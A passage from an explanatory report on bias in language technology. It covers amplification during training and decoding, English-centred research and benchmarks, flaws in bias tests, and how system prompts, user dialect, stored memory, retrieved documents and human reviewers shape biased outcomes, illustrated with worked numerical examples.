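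Training rewards those extra 10 points, but the gap between the districts among vague requests has grown from 20 points to 100. If the clear requests show no difference between districts and the classifier handles them perfectly, the overall gap grows from 5 points to 25. A few dialect spellings are enough for this to happen, even if the district isn't a separate input to the classifier.

The best-known evidence comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which trained a program to describe photographs by naming the activity and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures in the training set, but in only 16% of the program's descriptions of new pictures. Ordinary guessing could produce a change of that size. If, hypothetically, the program had identified the cook correctly in half the pictures and guessed "woman" in the rest, men's share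 would have fallen to about 16.5%.

Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 percentage points, and fewer than half showed any. In a second collection of 66 kinds of object, the average was 3.6 points. Amplification tended to be larger for activities and objects already strongly associated with one gender.

Readers may see different numbers for these results. In the study's own summary, the cooking disparity, meaning the gap between the shares of women and men, rises from 33% to 68%. Shah and colleagues write that women appeared in 58% of the kitchen captions and that models raised this to 63%. Neither of these last two figures is in the original paper, although the 5-point rise matches its average for activities.

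The program was also weak by present standards. It named the activity and filled a role correctly only about 24% of the time, so many of its predictions were guesses. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted its predictions as a batch to keep each activity's gender shares within 5 points of the training data where possible. Average amplification for activities on the test set fell from 4.2 points to 2.5, while accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%, so the exaggeration had contributed very little to accuracy. Men's share of the cooks still rose only to 20%.

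### When amplification happens

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups to control the bias exactly, inverting some images, as in a photographic negative, and leaving others alone. In one setting, they inverted 30% of the images in one class and 70% in the other. Inversion was unrelated to what an image showed, but a model could use it as a clue to the class.

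Models generally exaggerated the link between group and class, and amplification tended to grow with the bias in the data until that bias was nearly total. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. When the class was easier to recognise, models reduced the bias early in training. Dialect probably carries the higher risk of amplification, because a single spelling can reveal it, while urgency may depend on the whole message.

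Hall and colleagues found that very small models amplified bias the most, perhaps because they could learn only the easiest clues, and that amplification rose again in the largest models. The training setting with the least amplification was not the one with the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may end up with more bias than necessary. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) tested image generators trained on portraits that were 58% female, and found that the smallest model roughly matched that share while deeper ones exaggerated it.

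Stopping training too soon is another possible cause. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training on unbalanced groups can first produce a model that has learned little beyond the majority's patterns and needs more training to learn the minority's. If the minority is small, overall accuracy may barely improve during that extra training.

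An investigator can measure how much each type of error widens a gap between groups. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automatic marking of school answers, defines amplification as the gap in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. Suppose 50% of fluent speakers' answers and 40% of English learners' answers deserve a high mark. The model wrongly gives high marks to 6% of fluent speakers' answers and 3% of learners', and wrongly denies them to 4% and 9%, respectively. It therefore gives high marks to 50 + 6 − 4 = 52% of fluent speakers' answers and 40 + 3 − 9 = 34% of learners', and the gap grows from 10 points to 18. Undeserved high marks account for 6 − 3 = 3 of the 8 extra points and missed ones for 9 − 4 = 5, so the developer should start with the good answers by learners that the model marked down.

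### How the choice of the next word widens a gap

A text generator can exaggerate a difference after training has ended, most of all if it always picks the likeliest word. Most programs offer a milder version of this through a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability p<sub>i</sub> to

p<sub>i</sub>′ = p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/T</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/T</sup>

The sum runs over all possible next words, but the table assumes that "he" and "she" are the only options. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results, so a 60% share of "he" becomes 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

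| Temperature | "He" starts at 50% | "He" starts at 60% | "He" starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

A low temperature exaggerates an existing lean but can't create one from an even split. Developers often lower it to make answers more predictable and may not think of it as a decision about gender. To test whether temperature is a source of bias, an investigator can generate stories from the same prompts at several temperatures and count the pronouns. Image generators have similar settings, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing them can raise or lower bias without retraining.

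The effect can build up if developers train the next model on the output. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that has learned a 60% share for "he" writes it 69% of the time. A second model that learned this new share exactly and ran at the same setting would write "he" 84% of the time, and a third model would reach 96%. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) makes the same point with pictures of health workers who could be either nurses or doctors. If two thirds of the training examples are nurses, a model that always picks the likelier label makes the imbalance worse with each round of training, while one that labels a random two thirds as nurses keeps it steady.

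### Answering when the input leaves the question open

The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". In 2016, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues gave Google Translate two Turkish sentences with this pronoun, one about a doctor and one about a nurse. In English, the doctor became "he" and the nurse "she". The program used "she" for about a quarter of the 50 occupations they tried, and the gender association of the word vectors predicted the pronoun almost perfectly. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) describes the same behaviour in translations into Spanish, Russian, German and French.

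Drawing pronouns at random in the right proportions would correct the overall shares but not the individual sentences. Suppose 60% of the doctors in the Turkish texts are men:

| What the translator does | Wrong for men | Wrong for women | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "he" | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Writes "he" 60% of the time, at random | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| Shows both versions or asks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

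The random method matches the true shares but makes more mistakes. It is better to let the system leave the question open, an option the developer has to build into the task. A translation system could show both sentences or, in English, write "they".

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven recent chatbot models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to choose between members of different groups for positions of authority or shares of resources. The prompts gave no information about the people except their group membership. On average, the models refused 16.1% of the time, and 98% of the choices they did make followed the stereotype. Counting refusals, stereotyped choices made up at most about 82% of all responses.

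Kumar and colleagues at Enkrypt AI conclude that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it is not, but their averages do not consistently support this. Stereotyped answers were more common in the obvious test just described than in a sentence-completion task (81.5%). In another obvious test, where models chose the more plausible of two scenarios, the average was close to neutral at 53.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the stereotype only 15.6% of the time. The results show more clearly that the form of the question strongly affects how often models give stereotyped answers.

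### Exaggeration and sameness in current models

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models do more than reflect their training data, contrary to a common view. It cites studies that typically found larger effects in models' outputs than in the data or in people, and others in which many biases grew with each new generation of models. It adds that models favor machine-written text over human writing, which is hard to trace to the training data.

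Comparing a model with people gives weaker evidence of overamplification than comparing it with its training data. If a model stereotypes nurses more than survey respondents do, the web pages it learned from may already have stereotyped them that much. Few outsiders have the training text they would need to check this. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) points out that researchers lack studies that measure bias from the data through every stage of training, any of which could amplify, preserve or reduce it. According to the paper, no existing training method can make an image generator show women in a chosen share of pictures for each profession, and giving the training data the same share is not enough.

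Exaggeration can also make members of a group look alike. Suppose a model writes about a nurse and makes five independent choices, such as the nurse's gender and manner, each with a 70% chance of the stereotyped option. If it draws at random, only about 17% of the nurses will fit the stereotype in all five ways. If it always takes the most likely option, every nurse will. Kumar and colleagues found nearly this degree of sameness when models had to fill a blank with the name of a group. Models that answered almost always gave the stereotyped group, for flattering descriptions such as "pure" as well as for insulting ones. They refused insulting descriptions more often (for caste, 8.7% against 1.0% for flattering ones), so a filter that looks only for insults would miss the flattering half of the pattern.

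Averages can hide differences as well. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) asked four models real questions about jobs, education, money and health, in versions for men and for women, and compared how much information the answers contained. They found no significant difference in any of the four subjects overall, but substantial differences on most individual questions, which often cancelled out. The cancelling out doesn't help someone who asks only one question. An auditor repeating this test should also ask each question several times for the same gender, because random word choice alone will make some answers more informative than others.

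## Checking the research design and the tests

Someone chooses a language, a task and a way of measuring success before anyone collects text or trains a model. Hovy and Prabhumoye count these choices as a source of bias because they determine whose problems researchers can notice. If nobody at the council's supplier speaks the local dialect, nobody will think to test a few dialect requests during the first week, and a flat may flood before anyone notices the problem.

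### How English became the default

Work on English makes further work on English easier. Hovy and Prabhumoye add that people overrate the importance of whatever comes to mind easily, so researchers who see English everywhere come to treat it as normal. Its grammar is actually unusual. Early methods that predicted a word from the few before it worked well for English and became standard. This might not have happened if the field had started with Finnish, where a noun has many more forms.

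*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, an early count by Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by their labelled data sets and Wikipedia articles. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, or 88%, with about a billion speakers and almost no data. Numbers of speakers did not explain the gap in data. One official language with 29 million native speakers had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while another with 18 million had 5,500.

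The gap has since grown. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for 6,003 languages each December from 2020 to 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while languages near the bottom, such as Kuanyama and Wolaytta, gained about four. Another 2,171 languages had none. Breton, with some 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Developers' tastes also play a part. Microsoft's translator added Klingon, a language invented for television, in 2013, when Somali and Igbo had no machine translation.

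Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that these counts measure effort rather than quality. One good multilingual assistant may serve an Igbo speaker better than ten weak specialised models, so the gap in service could be smaller than the gap in counts. Checking this requires testing the assistant in Igbo, but tests are also unevenly spread across languages.

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically had tests for one to three kinds, often translation or simple classification, and almost no tests for safety or toxicity.

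Much of this material was translated from English. Uppadhyay and colleagues put the translated share at 56%, whereas *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that 61% of benchmarks are not translations. The two surveys cover different benchmarks and count them differently. Uppadhyay and colleagues count every language in every data set, so one English test translated into 50 languages counts 50 times. Most benchmarks may well be original while most of those available in small languages are translations. A translated bias test can miss local prejudices entirely, because it still covers the groups that mattered to its American authors.

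English also dominates benchmarks in specialised fields such as medicine. *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 medical benchmarks released between May 2023 and September 2026. English appeared in 88% of them and Spanish in about 15.

### Who reviews the work and who does it

Researchers who choose a language other than English may face unfair reviews. In *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 15,645 reviews of language-technology papers for comments that judged a paper by its language rather than its merits. The model found such comments in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% for papers on English. One reviewer wanted a study of Korean to cover Japanese as well, although its authors had claimed nothing about Japanese. Some comments were undeserved praise, but criticism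 was more than twice as common.

The model made mistakes, but on a hand-labelled sample it missed cases more often than it wrongly flagged them. Most of the public reviews are also of accepted papers. If such comments make a paper more likely to be rejected, the true rate is higher.

Hovy and Prabhumoye also blame the make-up of research teams. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, looked up 750 prominent authors and found that 34% of those working on bias, fairness and ethics were women, compared with 18% of those in other areas, such as translation and speech recognition. Only two of the 750 worked at African institutions. Tint did not test whether a team's make-up changes which faults it finds. If it does, the people most likely to notice a fault are scarcer among those who design systems than among those who study finished ones.

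Hovy and Prabhumoye recommend that researchers ask whether they would study a question if the data were harder to get, and whether the finding would hold in another language. They also pass on Emily Bender's advice to name the language of every study, even if it is English. Many authors still don't, and Barkhordar and colleagues had to assume English for papers that used well-known English test sets without naming a language. Naming the language doesn't produce data in other languages, such as Igbo, but it keeps readers from assuming that a result about English applies to language in general.

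### How a good average hides a failing group

Suresh and Guttag point out that an unrepresentative benchmark does more damage than one bad test, because many developers design their systems to score well on it. In their example, face analysis, dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common benchmarks, so programs that did badly on these women's faces still scored well. After researchers exposed this, some developers began to use more balanced image sets.

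Rankings of chatbots can have the same weakness. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a service that lets visitors try and compare chatbots. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts, although only an estimated 25.9% of internet users use it. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. Votes from these visitors are therefore weak evidence of which chatbot is best in Hindi.

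The council can have this problem with its own records. Suppose it tests two classifiers on 1,000 past requests, 50 of them from dialect writers.

| | Correct, other writers (950) | Correct, dialect writers (50) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 920 (96.8%) | 30 (60%) | 95.0% |
| Classifier B | 908 (95.6%) | 40 (80%) | 94.8% |

On the test, classifier A gets two more requests right per thousand than classifier B. Dialect writers sent 5% of the test requests, but their requests account for 40% of A's errors (20 out of 50). If they make up 25% of the city's residents and write as often as everyone else, A will be right about 88% of the time in use and B about 92%, so a representative test would have ranked B first.

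Even with a representative test set, the council has to score each group separately. If dialect writers really were 5% of residents, the overall scores of 95.0% and 94.8% would be accurate, but the council would still choose the classifier that fails them.

The test also needs enough requests from each group. With only 50, A's measured 60% could plausibly reflect a true figure anywhere from about 46% to 74%. To estimate it to within 5 points, the council would need about 370 dialect requests. Dialect requests make up only 5% of the records, so finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 7,400 requests. Collecting a separate dialect test would be cheaper.

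Even separate scores depend on what the tester counts. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared a program's ranking of job applicants with nine variants meant to reveal bias. All nine passed a check on how many of the original top ten stayed there, but measures of the ranking's stability and quality gave uneven results. An applicant who falls from first place to tenth doesn't change the result of the top-ten check, but would lose an interview with an employer who sees only the top three. One of the warnings also appeared for the unaltered ranking, so it indicated poor ranking in general rather than bias.

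### Faults in the bias tests

Every bias test has an ideal built into it. Talat and Blodgett set out the ideals behind four well-known ones:

| Test | What it compares | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT, the word-vector test by Caliskan and colleagues | How close two sets of words lie to two sets of attributes | No difference |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Predicted sentiment of two sentences that differ only in a person's gender or race | Equal scores |
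| CrowS-Pairs | Probabilities of a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyping one | Stereotype more probable in 50% of pairs |
| Regard score | How favourably generated sentences portray different groups | Equal scores |

A model can reach the ideal score of 50% on a test like CrowS-Pairs without being fair. If the test had 50 pairs about gender and 50 about race, a model that preferred the stereotype in every gender pair and its opposite in every race pair would get that score.

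The sentence pairs may be faulty. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, including CrowS-Pairs, and found that they often left unclear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about stereotypes.

Some invented sentence pairs show what can go wrong in a test. "The Irishman drank all evening" and "The teetotaller drank all evening" differ in more than nationality, and the second is improbable whatever a model has learned about the Irish. "Norwegians eat salmon" and "Malawians eat salmon" differ only in nationality, but a higher probability for the first may reflect facts about fishing, or that "Norwegians" is the more common word.

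Such faults can make an unbiased model appear biased. If they lead a model to choose the supposed stereotype in 30 of 100 pairs, and it splits evenly on the other 70, it scores 30 + 35 = 65%. Someone can catch this in an afternoon by reading the pairs, but not from the score alone.

### Scores taken inside the model

Researchers often measure bias in word vectors because it is quick and needs no finished system. They have generally assumed that less stereotyped vectors will produce a fairer system.

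Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption that bias measured in word vectors predicts bias in the systems built on them. They altered two kinds of word vectors in many steps to make them more or less stereotyped. At each step they took a WEAT score, then built a system on the vectors and measured its errors for different groups. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun referred to in English text, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish.

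No relationship held across the experiments. Pronoun resolution showed a moderate link with one kind of vector and none with the other. In hate-speech detection, most comparisons showed no link, and a few showed a negative one. The direction of the bias could also depend on the vectors. The English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women with one kind of vector, but 4 points lower with the other.

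Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different stereotypes. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the tests of the finished systems. The link became moderate to strong for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in use and applied it to a different data set, where the correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025).

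An internal score therefore predicts behaviour best when it uses the same material as a test of the finished system. A developer who has that material can usually run that test directly. Internal measures still help locate where a model stores a stereotype, but they are poor evidence that a product is fair.

Translating a test can also distort its results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version of WEAT had kept names such as "Amy", which are uncommon in Spanish and sound upper-class. Its nouns for science and art were also nearly all grammatically feminine, which by itself pulls their vectors towards those of other feminine words. The researchers had to rewrite the word lists to get meaningful scores.

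### Direct questions and indirect tasks

A chatbot can reject a stereotype when asked about it and still act on it in other tasks. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two methods adapted from psychology. In one, the model matches words with one of two groups. In the other, it chooses between two people for different roles, since people often reveal more bias when they compare candidates than when they rate each one alone. Eight models that looked unbiased on standard tests showed widespread stereotypes across race, gender, religion and health.

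The word-matching task requires the model to pair words, as does Sun and colleagues' test with "black" and "revolver". A model that knows a stereotype may therefore give it as the expected answer without using it in a decision. The task of choosing between people is closer to real use, so it gives better evidence of possible harm.

Kumar and colleagues' results showed that direct questions are not always the easier test to pass, so an assessor should pick the format closest to the intended use. For hiring software, that means full applications and realistic instructions, which brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

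### What developers report

Uppadhyay and colleagues also checked what developers published with 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Developers reported no multilingual tests for about a third of the models. They reported safety tests in several languages for only four: Tiny Aya, Command A, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the other 19, developers either tested safety only in English or reported no safety tests.

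For social bias, OpenAI and Anthropic both published results on BBQ for models they released in 2025. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) built this benchmark from multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some texts leave the answer open, such as a story in which an old man and a young man visit a phone shop and one of them needs help. The right answer to "Who needed help?" is then that nobody can tell. For these open questions the bias score is

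(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers naming a person − 1)

Two models can behave very differently and get the same bias score. Suppose that, on 1,000 open questions, one model answers "can't tell" 980 times and picks the stereotyped person in all 20 remaining cases. Its score is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The other names somebody 500 times and picks the stereotyped person in 260 of them, or 52%, so its score is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The second model guesses far more often but with almost no lean toward the stereotype, so a reader needs the accuracy as well as the bias score to tell the two apart.

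A low score shows that a model avoids guessing when "can't tell" is one of the answer choices. A request for a story about a phone shop offers no such option, so the model has to decide which character needs help.

Models may also have seen a public test during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing seven models' results on original and reworded questions. On PAWS-X, an older test of paraphrases, they found signs of earlier exposure in 67.9% of combinations of model and language. On MILU, a newer test of knowledge, they found none. Neither test measures social bias, but published bias tests are open to the same problem. Only three of the 23 releases came with any check for earlier exposure.

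### Questions to ask about a bias score

1. **What result counts as ideal?** Equal portrayal may suit a careers brochure and be wrong for a historical novel.
2. **Who is in the test, and how many?** Ask for each group's score, the number of items behind it and the margin of error.
3. **Do the items make sense?** Read at least 50, with someone from the group concerned, and check that each pair differs only in the group.
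4. **Does the test resemble the use?** Compare its language, its format and the answers it allows with what real users will send and receive.
5. **What happened when the model did answer?** Ask how often it refused or said "can't tell", and how the remaining answers split.
6. **Could the model have met the test before?** Reword some items, or write new ones, and see whether the score holds.

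## Checking how the system is used

Even a system that does well on a carefully designed test can cause harm if people use it for something else. Suresh and Guttag give the example of risk-assessment tools in criminal courts, which developers built to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. Courts may also use them to help decide how long a sentence to give. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of such tools in Kentucky, where testing a tool on its own, without the judge who reads the prediction and makes the decision, had created unrealistic ideas of its benefits.

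Deployment bias arises from how a system is used. It can arise in more ways with a generative model than with a classifier, because the model's answer depends on the operator's instructions, the user's wording, any stored facts about the user and any documents the system fetches. The answer's effect then depends on whether someone accepts, edits or ignores it.

### The operator's instructions

Users don't see the system prompt that a company writes for its product. The model's developer may have added its own instructions above that prompt, so perhaps nobody involved can read all the instructions.

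In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models which of 50 social groups their reader belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for a description of each group and measured how much the description's negativity varied with the reader's identity. In five of the six models, it varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. The difference was largest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the reader as a socialist, this model described centrists as keeping economic inequality going, but when the user's message gave the same identity, it described them as mostly middle-class professionals who value pragmatism.

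However, the system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", which the user's message lacked. The effect may therefore come from that instruction rather than from the use of the system prompt, but in either case one sentence from an operator changed how a model portrayed whole groups.

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of how instructions affect bias. They had Llama 3.3 70B write 800 career plans for imaginary graduates under each of two system prompts. One prompt told the model to go by the graduate's experience and skills, and the other told it to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones. The recommended job matched the stereotype in 35.1% of plans under the neutral prompt and 74.0% under the biased one. The model and the biographies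 were the same, so the instructions must have caused the difference.

Few operators would write such a prompt, but an ordinary one can also have side effects. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) examined image generators that use a language model to interpret requests. Removing their default system prompts reduced the gender associations that the language model added to neutral requests. An operator can run the same check by sending a few hundred typical requests with and without its system prompt.

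### The user's wording

The way people write reveals things about them. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models recommended harsher sentences when defendants' tweets were in African American English than when they were in standard English. Later researchers studied whether similar bias occurs when people ask a chatbot for advice.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 still answered Black and white users significantly differently on just under half of the medical questions, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. Overall, it was more likely to advise Black users than white users to see a doctor. When users asked what salary to request, the largest average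 gap between groups was just over $400, or 0.4% of a $100,000 salary.

These differences have several possible causes. Some users may have stated their identity outright, and the conversations also differed in subject. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so the study can't separate the effect of being Black from that of being African.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same identity across 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They also asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models guessed "Black" when the prompt contained a cue meant to suggest that the user was Black.

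| Cue | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| First name (three lists) | 8.6–35.6% | 4.7–11.2% |
| Dialect | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

The cues often led to opposite conclusions about bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users when tested with at least one cue and white users when tested with another. A result based on only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Results based on dialect differed from the majority most often and those based on names rarely did, so an auditor who tried several lists of names would get consistent results and might trust them too much.

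A model can treat people differently without guessing their race. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, but its answers to prompts in dialect differed by 4% to 8% from its answers to the same prompts in standard English. Telling such a model to ignore race would probably not help, because it may be reacting to the wording itself. Operators should test with the language their users write and report results separately for each cue, such as dialect.

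### Stored facts about the user

Some assistants keep information from one conversation to the next. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reports that ChatGPT can store a user's first name, and that its answers vary statistically when researchers change the name.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about other people's emotions. In one, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. The researchers put a user profile in the model's memory to see whether it changed the answer, even though the user's circumstances have no bearing on how Kevin feels. They wrote 30 profiles, each in an advantaged version with money and useful connections and a disadvantaged version without them.

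| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Seven of the 15 models showed a significant difference between the two versions. Six did better with advantaged users, and Qwen2.5 7B did better with disadvantaged ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference was 2.7 points, about one question on the 33-question test. Having a profile in memory at all lowered its score far more, by 10.8 to 13.5 points. An operator could avoid both effects by leaving the profile out of tasks that don't need it.

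Rules about what a system may store offer only partial protection. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), OpenAI does not allow ChatGPT to store sensitive data such as race, religion or health information unless the user asks it to. Even if ChatGPT always follows this rule, other facts can reveal a person's position in society. Fang and colleagues give the example of a single mother with two jobs, a description that doesn't mention race, religion or health.

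### Documents fetched to answer from

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the prompt before answering. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, lets a company use its own records without retraining the model. A biased document in the collection can therefore affect an answer even if it was not in the training data.

*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tests 16 models on questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark on which "can't tell" is sometimes the right answer. Along with the questions, the models received sentences retrieved from a collection of either stereotypes or reversed stereotypes. For questions about gender that the text leaves open, the score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones.

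| Model | No documents | Stereotyped documents | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (instruction-tuned) | −0.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of every model, including those that had shown almost no bias without them. The documents had much less influence when the question contained enough information to answer it.

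*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) found the opposite effect with ordinary text. When Llama 3 8B was given passages of about 250 words, its overall bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with C4, the web corpus in which Dodge and colleagues had found skewed associations with ethnic groups. This drop is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result because their collection consisted entirely of sentences about social groups, while most passages in an encyclopedia have nothing to do with a stereotype. The effect depends on which passages the search returns, so the operator should save them along with each answer.

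Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score to 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with C4. But Fang and colleagues found that models with built-in reasoning were less biased than their standard versions. An operator therefore has to test the product with the reasoning setting its users will have.

### The person who accepts or edits the result

Organisations often promise that a person will check what the system produces. In a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. This figure describes procedure and does not measure whether reviewers correct the system's output.

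The university's researchers tested this with 528 people, who chose among five job candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. Similar participants showed no preference without the biased advice, so the participants' own prejudice is unlikely to be the main source of the bias.

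*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, reports that biased recommendations could sway even people who thought the advice was poor. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with political bias. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, divided a city budget after talking to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those given a biased chatbot moved towards its side even when it was not their own, and noticing the bias did not reduce its effect.

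Human review can still make a system's recommendations fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) measured how fairly recruiters' shortlists treated men and women, where a higher score is fairer. The software's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recommendations that recruiters had reviewed scored 0.791, and manual searches scored 0.813. Reviewers closed about four fifths of the gap between the software and a manual search.

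All these people were choosing between options, but Hossain and colleagues studied people writing, which is closer to an editor's work. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a graduate described in a short biography. Some had no AI help, and others used an assistant with one of the two system prompts described earlier. A classifier measured the share of sentences about independence or achievement, and the last column shows how much higher that share was for men.

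| Help with writing | Job matched the stereotype | Men's lead in achievement language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 11.7 points |
| Neutral assistant | 39.0% | 3.2 points |
| Biased assistant | 71.4% | 24.2 points |

None of the 42 students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. The design of the task may explain this better than carelessness does. Each student saw one biography, about either a man or a woman, so nobody could compare the assistant's suggestions for the two. A suggestion that a woman become a teacher looks reasonable to someone who can't see that the assistant told a man with the same record to become an engineer.

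Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, and two of the hiring study's researchers could cite results like these to support that argument.

### What an editor can and can't catch

News organisations use language models for several different jobs, and each is open to bias in its own way.

| Task | Where to look for bias | What an editor can't see in the finished text |
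|---|---|---|
| Draft based on the archive | Fetched documents | Which old articles the model used |
| Summary | Operator's instructions | What the model left out |
| Headline | Operator's instructions | Headlines on similar stories about other groups |
| Translation | The model's own guesses | Whether the original left a person's gender open |
| Chatbot for readers | Reader's wording and stored facts | The answer, which goes straight to the reader |

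Suppose a newspaper's policy is that an editor reads every AI-assisted article before publication. This policy can't cover the chatbot. For the other tasks, the editor may catch a wrong name or an insulting phrase, but a difference in how the paper treats two groups may exist only across many articles.

Take an imagined newspaper that uses a model to summarise court reports. Its style guide allows a defendant's nationality only where it is relevant, which is equally rare for local and foreign defendants. In one month the model writes 200 summaries:

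| Defendants | Summaries | Nationality in the model's draft | Nationality in the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 150 | 18 (12%) | 18 (12%) |
| Foreign | 50 | 15 (30%) | 12 (24%) |

An editor who handles ten summaries a week will see two or three about foreign defendants, and usually no more than one that mentions nationality. Each mention is accurate, so the editor has little reason to question it. Over the month, though, the gap in the drafts is 18 points, which chance would rarely produce. The editors removed three mentions, which reduced the gap by a third, to 12 points.

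The newspaper can calculate this only if it keeps the drafts. It should also count mentions in summaries that its journalists wrote before they had the tool. If the gap was already 18 points then, the model may be reproducing the newspaper's habit, perhaps because someone put old summaries in the prompt as examples.

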